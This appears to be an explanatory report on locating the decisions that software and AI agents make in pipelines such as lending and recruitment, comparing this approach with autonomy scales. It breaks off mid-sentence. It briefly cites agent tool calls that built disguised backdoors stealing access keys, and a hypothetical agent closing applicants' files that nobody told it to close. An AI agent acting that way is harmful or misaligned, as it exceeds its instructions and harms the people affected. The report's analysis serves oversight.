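# Identifying Which Decisions Are Delegated to AI Systems

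## What is a delegated decision?

Banks, hospitals, software companies and social networks divide much of their work between people and computer programs. A program reads the loan application, list of symptoms, bug report or reported post, and a person may review the case, approve an action or stop it. People usually describe such an arrangement by its autonomy, meaning how much the system does without human involvement. Another way to describe it is to name the decision the program makes. A loan application illustrates most of the terms needed to compare the two descriptions.

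*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes how German banks handle consumer loans of up to about one million euros, based on a roundtable and on interviews with nineteen experts in and around the lending business. An applicant fills in a form, online or at a branch. The bank's software combines what the bank already knows about the applicant (income, spending, account history) with a credit score from an outside agency, usually the German firm Schufa, and displays a coloured light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. If the light is yellow, the application goes to a risk analyst, who weighs further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software.

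A *pipeline* is the whole sequence of human and machine steps that leads from a case to an outcome, here from the form to the loan or the refusal. Many of the steps involve no choice. Copying the applicant's income into the bank's records, for example, can go wrong, but nobody has to decide anything. A *decision point* is a step at which a case could go more than one way and the choice affects the outcome. Setting the colour of the light and the analyst's review are both decision points.

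A *consequential decision* is a choice that changes what happens to someone or something in a way that matters or is hard to undo. Refusing a family's mortgage qualifies, but choosing the wording of a reminder about a missing payslip normally does not. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a similar threshold, restricting fully automated decisions only where they have legal effects on a person or affect that person about as seriously. Davis and Schwemer (2023) analyse the article at length in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*.

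A yellow light is a *routing decision*, a choice about who or what handles a case next, and how soon. It neither grants nor refuses anything. Green and red lights also route cases, because an application that gets either one does not normally reach the analyst.

A *delegated decision*, finally, is one that the machine's output settles unless a person steps in. The red pile comes close to a pure example. According to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of the same research from the Berlin institute that led it, when the data are clear, front-desk staff have no authority to decide. They can still step in when a case is unusual enough. One bank advisor told the researchers about a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension was due to start. The money comfortably covered the gap, but no existing rating system could account for it,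 so the software treated him as having no income, and only a person could overrule the resulting refusal.

Bankers resist the idea that they have delegated anything. A credit risk expert insisted to Züger and colleagues that "people make the decisions", and gave the example of an analyst who approves a loan despite a poor rating. This describes the yellow pile fairly, but it fits the red and green piles less well. How well it describes lending as a whole depends on how many applications land in each pile and how often staff overrule a red or green light. Interviews can establish the procedure, but they are a poor way to get those counts.

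The software in these banks follows if-then rules that bank management chose. It is not AI in the current sense, although some of the staff who use it every day called it AI. The definition applies to it anyway, because saying that a program "decides" means only that its output settles what happens next, however the program works internally. A decision can therefore pass to a hand-written rule as completely as to a neural network.

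### Doing, choosing and answering for it

The phrase "handing something over to AI" conflates doing a task, making a choice within it, and being answerable for the result, though a different party can fill each of these roles.

How much a step in a process decides depends on what the people and programs further along do with its output, not on how much of the work it does. A bank's program might collect an applicant's payslips, work out the household budget, check the figures for errors and draft the contract, then leave an analyst to approve or refuse the loan on the merits. The program has done nearly all the work but decided little, provided its budget summary leaves out nothing the analyst would have wanted to know. Schufa, a German credit agency, lends no money and contributes only a score to the bank's procedure. Yet a German court found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse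 a loan "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) recounts. The case went up to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision in so far as banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit, according to its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). If lenders regularly set the score aside, it would be only advice.

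Being answerable for a decision is also different from making it. A bank that refuses a loan answers to the applicant, whoever or whatever produced the refusal. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a credit officer who personally approves every loan, but only after software has assigned the risk score, filtered the evidence and presented one option as the default. The signature on the contract shows who is accountable, but not who or what shaped the choice. Bader's piece is opinion and offers no measurements, but this distinction doesn't depend on them.

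People make much the same distinctions when researchers ask them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI, from booking travel to managing money. In their written answers, respondents often favoured letting the AI carry out large parts of a task while a person kept the final say. Most of the software developers in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) also accepted work that AI had produced but kept the decisions about it.

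The research literature uses the word "delegation" less consistently. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it more broadly, as the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and some basis for trust. A delegated decision in the sense used for the loan is narrower than either. It concerns only what determines the result, so a bank can delegate the decision to refuse a loan and remain fully responsible for the refusal.

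### Two kinds of machine

Most programs that make delegated decisions follow one of two designs. The simpler is the *classifier*, a program that assigns each case to a category. It typically computes a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the case is to belong to the category, then compares the score with a *threshold*, a cut-off that somebody set beforehand. A spam filter with a threshold of 0.9 removes every message that scores above 0.9. A classifier can also have two thresholds, so that scores above the upper one count as yes, scores below the lower one count as no, and a person decides the uncertain cases in between. The bank's traffic light has the same three bands but assigns cases to them by rules.

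*Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) reports results for such a design applied to legal clauses. The developers chose the pair of thresholds that worked best on one set of examples, then tested it on another. In one version, the program settled 98.6% of the new examples by itself and got 1.2% of those wrong. So out of every thousand clauses, about 14 went to a person, and about 12 were decided wrongly without going to one. Moving either threshold slightly changes which clauses a person sees, and someone can make that change without reading any clauses.

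An *AI agent* selects intermediate steps, acts, examines the result and carries on without approval at every stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contrasts this with a system that answers a question and stops. Current agents mostly combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with tools such as a web browser, a company database or the ability to run code. Suppose that a bank tells an agent to clear its backlog of loan applications. The agent might write to applicants for missing documents, choose which files to open first, accept a blurred payslip, and close the files of people who have not replied within a week. Closing those files is a decision that matters to the applicants, even though nobody specifically asked for it. *Babysitting AI Agents* observes that people instruct agents in ordinary and often vague language, which leaves the agent more discretion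 over how to carry out the task. An agent's decision points depend partly on the steps it happens to take, so they are harder to identify in advance than those of a classifier, whose design specifies the score, threshold and categories.

### Where the person stands

People exercise most of their control over AI systems in three ways, two of which have unhelpful names. "Human in the loop" generally means an *approval gate*, where nothing happens until a person agrees. "Human on the loop" means a *veto*, where the outcome goes ahead by default but a person can stop or change it. The third way is to set *advance limits*, which are rules, thresholds and permissions fixed before the system runs, and then let it work within them.

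People use "human in the loop" in different ways. Computer scientists often mean someone who labels examples while a model is being trained. Züger and colleagues extend the phrase to anyone who significantly influences the quality of decisions at any stage of a system's life, which includes the managers who write the bank's rules and perhaps even the applicant who fills in the form. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the roles more strictly, by whether the process could produce a result without the person. By that definition, a compulsory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become.

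They also use the example of a self-driving car to show why the labels suit single decisions better than whole machines, since whether a human is in the loop can vary from one of the car's decisions to another. The car might ask the driver to confirm each lane change, which is a gate. It might choose its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, which is a veto. And it might brake in an emergency faster than any driver could react, so that humans control only the settings adjusted beforehand, such as the braking system's sensitivity.

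German lending also mixes the arrangements. Management's rules are limits set in advance. A yellow light creates a gate, because the loan waits for the analyst. A green light formally creates one too, because an advisor approves the loan, but according to HIIG the advisor has no authority to decide otherwise when the data are clear. The light therefore determines the result even though a person has to act. Whether this is a delegated decision depends on whether following the light counts as stepping in, which the definition alone does not settle.

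### The thesis and its tests

This report examines the thesis that a system is better described by the consequential decision it makes than by its overall autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as an agent's ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. Autonomy is usually expressed on an *autonomy scale*, which ranks systems by how much they do without human involvement. One scale that the paper reproduces starts with AI as a tool and rises through consultant and collaborator to expert. Autonomy and decision-making are different properties, and *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, warns against equating delegated decision authority with autonomy.

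Upstart, an American lending marketplace, illustrates the difference between describing a system by its autonomy and describing it by its decisions. The company supplies AI models to more than a hundred banks and credit unions, and it reported that 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated (Upstart, 2026). This figure measures autonomy, which is useful to an investor who wants to know how much staff time each loan takes. But it covers only loans that were made, and only about one rate inquiry in five that quarter ended in a loan. Presumably some of the other inquirers turned down an offer and others never got one. To describe the marketplace by its decisions, one would need to know which applicants the software turns away and whether anyone can reverse those rejections.

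The thesis needs evidence that identifying the decision delegated to a system adds useful information to its autonomy rating. It would be supported if systems with the same rating differed sharply in whom they harm when they fail, and if overseers could tell from the decision where to look. It would also be supported if two people who examined the same pipeline separately named the same decision.

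A system's decisions might not be clearly identifiable, and this is the most obvious way that describing the system by its delegated decisions could fail. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) point out that when a process has several stages, it can be ambiguous where the decision lies, and an early automated step can rule out outcomes before any person gets involved. Davis and Schwemer argue that the law should also count recommendations as decisions if they lead to a particular result for someone. That may be good law, but it is less useful for describing systems, because one pipeline could then contain dozens of decisions, too many for a list of them to be a useful description. Agents are even harder to describe this way if their decisions cannot be listed until they have already made them.

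The thesis would also be weaker if measuring autonomy were enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a system that runs without approval has more opportunities to turn one instruction into a series of consequential actions. If the length of an unsupervised run predicts most of the harm, that single number would be easier to produce and to compare across products than an inventory of decisions. Which description is better depends on its purpose, and a regulator sorting hundreds of products may well need a different one from an applicant contesting one refusal.

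## What do scales of autonomy measure, and what do they miss?

The best-known autonomy scale comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator and a computer could share control of such a vehicle, including its mechanical arms and sensors. They described ten ways of dividing a job between the two. In the wording that most later work uses, the levels are roughly these:

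1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
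9. The computer acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 2 to 4 describe how far the computer narrows the options before a person chooses. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes. From level 7 upwards the computer always chooses, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told. A single number therefore combines how a choice is prepared, whether a person must permit it and how it is reported, none of which depends on what the choice is about. A computer at level 7 might be adjusting a pump or refusing a mortgage. Miller (2005) similarly observes in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* that the ten levels describe the relationship between person and machine but reveal little about what either of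 them is doing.

The German banks' traffic-light software sits at different levels of the scale for different applicants. With a yellow light, the software supplies figures and the analyst decides, which is near the bottom of the scale. A red light is formally at level 5, because a member of staff has to act on it, but in practice it is nearer to level 7, because staff normally have to follow it.

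### Four stages instead of one

Sheridan later helped to revise the scale. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They rated the level of automation from low to high separately for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

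The four-stage version fits the bank much better. The software rates high on gathering and analysis for every application, but its rating on choosing is high for red and green applications and low for yellow ones. The ten-level scale blurs this difference between the piles, while the four-stage version shows that it arises at the choosing stage. Parasuraman and colleagues also listed the consequences of a wrong decision among the factors to consider before automating a stage. Their version therefore partly locates decisions.

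A high rating for the choosing stage does not specify what the machine chooses. Miller regards the four stages as coarse groups of specific tasks. Instead of rating information gathering "high", he would state that the automation decides how to point and configure the sensors, then reports this to the operator. His example also shows that choices are made outside the choosing stage. Similarly, if a program chooses which evidence a credit officer sees, a rater would probably classify that as information gathering.

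### Scales for AI agents

Most recent autonomy scales for AI agents derive from a single scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and they name five levels after the user's remaining role. They illustrate all five with one request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

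At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and looks for sources while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document on request. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides up the plan with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives the agent feedback and preferences but may not be able to edit its work directly. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read a log of the agent's actions and press an emergency off-switch.

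Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as something its developers choose, separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can have a low level if its developers make it consult the user before every step. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, their term for the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends a good deal on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

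In their example, a level 4 agent chooses which datasets to download and analyse, and ignores articles it cannot open. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm that a casual document with bullet points will do. "Approver" is an accurate name for this user, but the user approves only the format. The choice of evidence probably affects the report's conclusions far more, and the agent makes that choice alone unless the user thought beforehand to list it among the actions that need approval.

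Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, base their scale of autonomy on the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers publishes for self-driving cars. At A.0, a system can do only what its principal (the person or people directing it) dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task, and at A.2 several, with the principal ready to take over at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for "critical determinations". At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

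In addition to this ladder, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the complexity of an agent's goals, its generality (the range of tasks it can handle) and its efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings). The efficacy rating combines how much an agent can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly in the physical world. An agent with modest powers over physical objects can score as high as one with larger powers that has to work through people.

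They rate both AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with tools such as a web browser, at A.3 for autonomy. The worst AlphaGo can do is lose a game, while Claude can change things on other people's computers. So two systems with the same autonomy rating can do very different amounts of harm, as we would expect if the thesis about decisions were right. However, the efficacy ratings (E.1 for AlphaGo and E.3 for Claude) capture much of this difference without naming any decision. But they don't distinguish between one agent's actions, so Claude stays at E.3 whether it is looking up a train time or cancelling somebody's booking.

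Raters also need some knowledge of the decisions to use the middle levels of both scales. To place a system at A.3, they must judge which determinations are critical, and Feng and colleagues concede that it may be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential enough to need approval. AlphaGo chooses every move by itself, but it is rated A.3 because people start and end its games, handle technical problems and make sure it follows tournament rules. A rater who thought the moves were the critical determinations could defend a higher level.

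### The case against levels

The US armed services spent a good deal of time and money defining levels of autonomy for drones and other unmanned vehicles. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, recommended that the Department of Defense abandon these levels. A mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and each can divide the work differently between person and computer. A drone might follow its route by itself while an operator controls the camera, which puts it at two levels simultaneously. The division can change when the drone lands.

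The board also thought that planners had misread Sheridan. His levels described how operator and computer were sharing the work at a given moment of a mission, but the services had treated them as milestones to reach in turn. Programmes then tried to give the computer more functions, when they should have asked what operator and computer could achieve together. According to the board, this led to brittle designs that needed extra staff to fill the gaps. Sheridan himself had remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

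The replacement it proposed comes fairly close to describing a system by the decisions delegated to it. Designers would state which cognitive functions belong to the computer and which to a person, for each phase of the mission and each rank from vehicle operator to mission commander. They would also state the trade-offs, such as between software that performs best on expected missions and software that copes with surprises. Murphy and Shields (2012), in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, a briefing by the panel's two chairs, asked for designs that address "delegation of decisions within the mission context".

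The board's advice is expert judgement about how to design and buy vehicles. The board wanted the military to use more autonomy, and one of its complaints was that talk of levels fed commanders' fears of computers acting without limits. A regulator who wants to sort systems by risk has a different problem, and levels that make a poor engineering roadmap might still help with that.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) extended the board's criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, though their view is not entirely independent, since one of the four, David Woods, had sat on the board's panel. They argue that "autonomy" covers two different properties: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than they were allowed to be in practice, because a failure would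 have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely. The reverse, a machine with plenty of freedom and too little competence, is much more worrying, yet a single scale can give both kinds of machine the same middling score.

Bradshaw and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an order, because it is not always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, had the same problem when they tried to rate real agents. One agent might ask for approval only after trying several search tools, and another after every mouse click. Cihon and colleagues could not say which was more autonomous without knowing what kinds of action the approvals covered.

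Miller proposed a way around this problem several years before the board's report. He describes delegation by three properties that make up a "delegation space". *Abstraction* is the breadth of the task. An assistant whose boss says "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has more to decide than one told which website to use and what kind of flight to book. *Authority* is how far the assistant can go without permission, and *aggregation* is how many resources the assistant controls, such as a spending limit of $5,000 instead of $100.

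Usefully, the scheme lets authority vary within a task. In Miller's example, a drone flies over a target and photographs it. The computer might need approval to launch the drone, have full authority over the route, and only recommend how to take the photograph. A standing rule that a person must approve any release of weapons would limit the computer's authority over that step alone. The result is nearly an inventory of decision points with a level of authority attached to each. But the scheme doesn't measure how much each decision matters, so the importance of the weapons rule has to be judged separately.

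*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, 2015) treats the type of decision as a separate dimension of autonomy, alongside the machine's complexity and people's control over it. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a machine can be more autonomous on one of these dimensions without being more autonomous on the others. Scharre has illustrated this with a toaster and a land mine. Both are mechanically simple, and neither needs a person once it has been set. A scale of human involvement would rate them about equal, even though the decisions delegated to them are very different.

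### Autonomy and risk in a million actions

Toasters and land mines show that autonomy and danger can come apart in principle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from agents in use. The company, which develops the Claude models, took a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* from customers who build on its models. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. Claude then rated the calls from 1 to 10 on two scales. Low autonomy meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently. Low risk meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and high risk that it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. Some of the clusters at the extremes were these:

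| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring of the health of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending reminders about meetings | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Installing bug fixes in live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 2.9 | 4.8 |
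| Building disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

An overseer who reviewed this list from most to least autonomous would review health checks and meeting reminders before the sodium. But the clusters come from lists of extreme cases, so they show that autonomy and risk can diverge, but not how often. The backdoors score high on both autonomy and risk, although Anthropic suspects that many such actions were security tests.

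A model, Claude, produced the scores. It can apply the same two questions to a million actions, which no team of people could do in reasonable time, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying calls. The scores show roughly where agents are active. A gap as wide as the one between 8.0 and 1.1 is unlikely to be the result of rating error, but I would put little weight on a difference of a few tenths of a point.

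Anthropic compared the ratings with internal data where it could.

The scores describe how an action looked to Claude, not the harm it did. Claude could not tell whether a trade was real or simulated, or whether a person checked the result later. The score of 2.2 for cryptocurrency might reflect small stakes, simulated trades or a lenient view of financial losses. Claude was also the model behind the agents, so a danger it tends to overlook could be present in their behaviour and missing from the scores. By the same method, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That 0.8% is about 8,000 actions in the sample, and an autonomy score would not help anyone find them.

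The sodium example may not involve a delegated decision, which weakens it as evidence for describing systems by their decisions. An autonomy score of 2.9 suggests that the agents were mostly following instructions, so a person had probably decided to move the chemicals and the agents carried out that dangerous action. Identifying delegated decisions also requires knowing what else the agent could have done, and Anthropic's sample treats each call in isolation.

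### The case for levels

Legal rules usually have to put each system on one side of a line, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who writes about autonomous weapons, objects that measuring autonomy on several axes is needlessly precise for that purpose. This is a good argument against scoring every weapon for complexity, but a weaker one against naming the decision that is delegated. Crootof's own definition, in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), covers weapons that can independently select and engage targets, so it depends on one particular decision. Article 22 of the GDPR likewise depends on the decision as well as on the automation.

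Researchers who study how people work with machines have defended levels on other grounds. David Kaber, in *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling* (2018), accepts that the existing frameworks rest on assumptions that need better evidence, but argues that they give designers a set of options to consider. They also let experimenters keep a task the same, raise the level of automation, and measure how workload and performance change. Kaber would improve the frameworks with better models and more data. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning replied in the same journal that it might be time to abandon levels altogether. They doubted that levels had done much to help designers of complex workplaces such as nuclear control rooms, or that findings from simplified laboratory tasks would hold there. This dispute is largely about predicting human performance, and a scale that fails at that could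 still be a reasonable way to sort products.

Whether a scale works may depend mainly on whether the systems it compares do the same task. The levels for self-driving cars are informative because all cars have to steer, brake and deal with other traffic. If one car needs a driver who is ready to take over and another does not, the difference matters to anyone who buys, insures or regulates them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want similar levels for agents so that regulators can match oversight to autonomy, with periodic review for the most restricted agents and continuous monitoring for highly autonomous ones. Applied across very different tasks, that rule would put a highly autonomous agent that sends meeting reminders under closer watch than a restricted one that handles medical records.

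Levels can also help the people who use agents. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were uncertain about their own role, and some were wrong about when they had to take over. A level could tell them "you are the approver", which is easier to remember than a list of forty decision points.

Autonomy scales can also be used to compare products. Cihon and colleagues rated ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, by reading their code instead of running them. This is cheaper and safer than live testing, and it could make it practical to compare large numbers of agents or successive versions of one. Three researchers rated each application low, middle or high on five attributes, including the actions it can take and how it involves people. Seven of the ten got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement,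 which means they never consult the user.

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to trace in the code. The low agreement on actions is a problem for rating autonomy this way, and at least as serious a problem for identifying an agent's decisions, which requires knowing what the agent can do.

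A single number is especially convenient for tracking change over time. Anthropic measures how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it stops, as well as how often users approve actions automatically or interrupt. The typical stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds throughout the months it studied. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An inventory of decisions would probably not have revealed that trend, and it may be impossible to write one in advance for open-ended agents. The duration is ambiguous, though, because harder tasks increase it, faster models reduce it, and the mix of users was also changing. Anthropic calls it an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

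Feng and colleagues go further and propose that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates*, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. Evaluators would set the level by first running the agent without help, then adding more and more human involvement until it passed a set of tasks. This method is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. An incompetent agent whose owner lets it run alone would fail the unassisted round and be assigned a lower level than the one at which it operates. Feng and colleagues also note that the levels are a limited guide to risk. A level 4 agent that can earn money for itself after one click of approval poses much the same risk as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

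## How can one find the decision that the machine makes?

Organisations can be wrong about which decisions they have delegated. *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* describes how the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, contacted 37 employers during 2025 that it expected to be using automated recruitment tools. Most of them thought they were probably not using automated decision-making (ADM), which in UK law means making significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. After hearing how the employers used the tools and reading documents such as their privacy notices and risk assessments, the regulator concluded that 16 of the 37 probably were. Because it had selected employers it expected to use such tools, this proportion is weak evidence about employers in general.

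The employers may simply have looked at the end of the process, where a person chooses whom to hire. A more reliable search starts from what happens to the applicants and works backwards:

1. List the outcomes that people care about, including the ones that nobody announces.
2. Trace back from each outcome to every step that separates the cases that reach it from the cases that do not.
3. At each of these steps, ask what happens if no person acts.
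4. Find the unseen cases, which the machine settles and no person looks at.
5. Where a person acts after the machine, measure how much the machine's output influences the outcome.

An analyst can get as far as the unseen cases with documents, interviews and some counting. Measuring influence usually takes an experiment.

### Working back from the outcomes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for five identical jobs at a company. An AI program reads the applications and passes 50 of them to a manager, who interviews those applicants and hires five. The company will say that the manager makes the hiring decisions, and it will be right, because nobody gets a job without the manager's agreement.

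But rejection is also an outcome, and it happens to 995 people. The manager rejects 45 of them after an interview. The program rejects the other 950, about 95% of all rejections, and no person reads their applications. Anyone who studies only the final step, where the manager makes every hire, will miss these 950 rejections.

A process can have human input and still leave some people without any. This is one of the problems that Binns and Veale identify in their article on multi-stage decisions, according to Mireille Hildebrandt's 2022 review for Jotwell. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO asks employers who rely on human involvement to apply it consistently to all candidates at a given stage. An employer whose staff read only the applications that a program rates highly would not be doing this, however carefully they read them.

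Tracing back means looking for every step that could lead to different outcomes for two applicants, including steps that look like clerical work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) can help identify such steps. The EU's AI Act treats AI systems for certain uses, such as recruitment and visa applications, as high-risk, but it exempts systems that do only minor tasks. Under the draft, a program that scans visa files, sorts the documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could qualify for the exemption. It would not qualify if it ranked or hid documents, or labelled some "useful" and others "less useful". An official who is short of time may never open a document labelled "less useful", even if it would have helped the applicant get a visa.

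The draft also distinguishes between supplying general information, such as the legal provisions that apply, and recommending a result in a particular case. Only general information can count as preparation. A company cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring that a person be involved.

These guidelines classify products by their intended purpose, so they can miss decisions that depend on how an office works. Under the draft, a program that spots incomplete forms and starts returning them to applicants could count as a narrow procedural task. But if a third of the applicants never send the form back, this step separates people who get a visa from people who do not, and it belongs on the list.

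There is no natural place to stop tracing a decision back. Before the program reads any applications, somebody has decided what the job requires and where to advertise it. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems often exercise authority before any final decision, by turning merit into a score or need into a predicted cost, and so help determine which options people have. That is a fair point, but an analyst who traced every earlier influence would never finish. A workable rule is to start the analysis where a case enters the pipeline, which here is the application. This rule leaves out people who never saw the advertisement, even if a program chose who would see it.

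### What happens if nobody acts?

After listing the steps, the analyst needs to work out what each person in the pipeline can actually change. Baum and Laux define gates and vetoes by what would happen without the person. The process would produce no output at a gate, but would go ahead under a veto.

One way to apply the definitions is to imagine that the person goes on holiday and nobody covers for them. Cases wait for their return if they are a gate, but all go through without review if they hold a veto. Sheridan's scale puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels of automation, 5 and 6, but Baum and Laux object that the person's role changes in kind between them.

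A person can veto a machine's output only if they can act before the outcome takes effect. A supervisor who reads last week's log can change the settings for next week, but can't stop the cases in the log, whose outcomes have already taken effect. If the results wait in a batch until the supervisor checks them, the supervisor can still stop them, even days after the machine produced them.

The answer also depends on which decision one asks about. The driver of Baum and Laux's self-driving car is a gate for lane changes, holds a veto over the route, and can only adjust emergency braking beforehand. Even "navigation" is too broad a description, because it covers more than one decision. The driver is a gate for the destination, which the car cannot set or change without the driver, but the car steers around traffic jams by itself unless the driver objects.

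Hiring divides in a similar way, by outcome. If the manager goes on holiday, the program still rejects 19 out of every 20 applicants, but nobody is hired. The manager is therefore a gate for hires and has no role in the program's rejections. Baum and Laux's definitions work for each outcome separately, but not for recruitment as a whole. There, the manager is not a gate, because rejections go out without them, and does not merely hold a veto, because nobody is hired without them.

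### One recruitment tool in three pipelines

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, applied this kind of tracing to a real product. A municipality considering an AI recruitment tool commissioned an assessment before installing it. The researchers interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the tool's vendor for more than ten hours in total, and studied documents from the municipality and the vendor. They then diagrammed every step that takes in information about candidates and passes something on.

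In the municipality's existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each score every application on a four-point scale. They then meet to choose a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates take a personality test and have an interview, somebody checks their references, and the hiring manager makes the final choice.

The tool first removes candidates who lack a mandatory requirement. It then interviews the others by text chat and scores their answers, using a mixture of fixed rules and language models. It does not use the CV for scoring. It produces a ranked list of candidates with a score for each question. The researchers modelled three ways of fitting the same tool into the municipality's process.

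| Integration | What the tool takes over | Who or what shortlists the candidates who meet the hard requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Receiving applications and checking mandatory requirements | Recruiter and manager, who have scored the candidates themselves |
| Assessment | The above, plus the first scoring | Recruiter and manager, who work from the tool's ranking |
| Full | The above, plus the shortlisting meeting | The tool's ranking and a cut-off |

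To find out who rejects a candidate, Brännström and colleagues start from the group of rejected candidates and follow the diagram upstream. The path from the shortlisting stage passes through a meeting of people in the minimal and assessment versions, but only through the tool in the full version. They conclude that in the full version the tool's judgement alone excludes the candidates below the cut-off, and that the people who hold the later interviews cannot reach or reconsider them. A recruiter in this version could not say whether one of those candidates met the job criteria.

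The tool is the same in all three versions, so a rating of the tool alone would also be the same. This is a significant source of error in evaluation, because the difference between the versions is visible only in the pipeline.

The finding is less clear-cut because the tool checks mandatory requirements in every version. Even the minimal version rejects some people whom nobody in the municipality sees. Applying a rule about a compulsory qualification may require little judgment, and the municipality helps write the rules. But the German banks' managers also wrote the rules behind the red light, and the light still determined the outcome.

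The other complication is that, for a minority of candidates, the vendor had outsourced human evaluators score the answers instead of the software. Neither the recruiter nor the candidate could tell when this had happened. In the full version, a person would therefore have read the answers of some candidates below the cut-off, but that person would have been someone outside the municipality with no say in where the cut-off was set. After the assessment, the vendor had to disclose which candidates had been scored by people.

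The study models what each arrangement would permit. The municipality had not yet integrated the tool, so there are no counts of how many people each version would reject. Brännström co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment, and the details are hard to check because the municipality's process and the vendor's product are anonymous. Neither problem does much to weaken the main result, which follows from the structure of the pipeline and would hold whether the tool was good or bad.

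The assessment version is the hardest to interpret. People still choose the whole shortlist, but they come to the meeting without having scored anyone. They can accept the ranking without effort, while departing from it requires them to read through each candidate's detailed scores. Brännström and colleagues expect people at the meeting to lean towards the ranking. They may well be right, but a diagram cannot show how strong that tendency would be.

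### Measuring influence

Influence is how much the final outcome changes when only the machine's output changes. For a machine that answers yes or no, one can write it as a difference between two probabilities:

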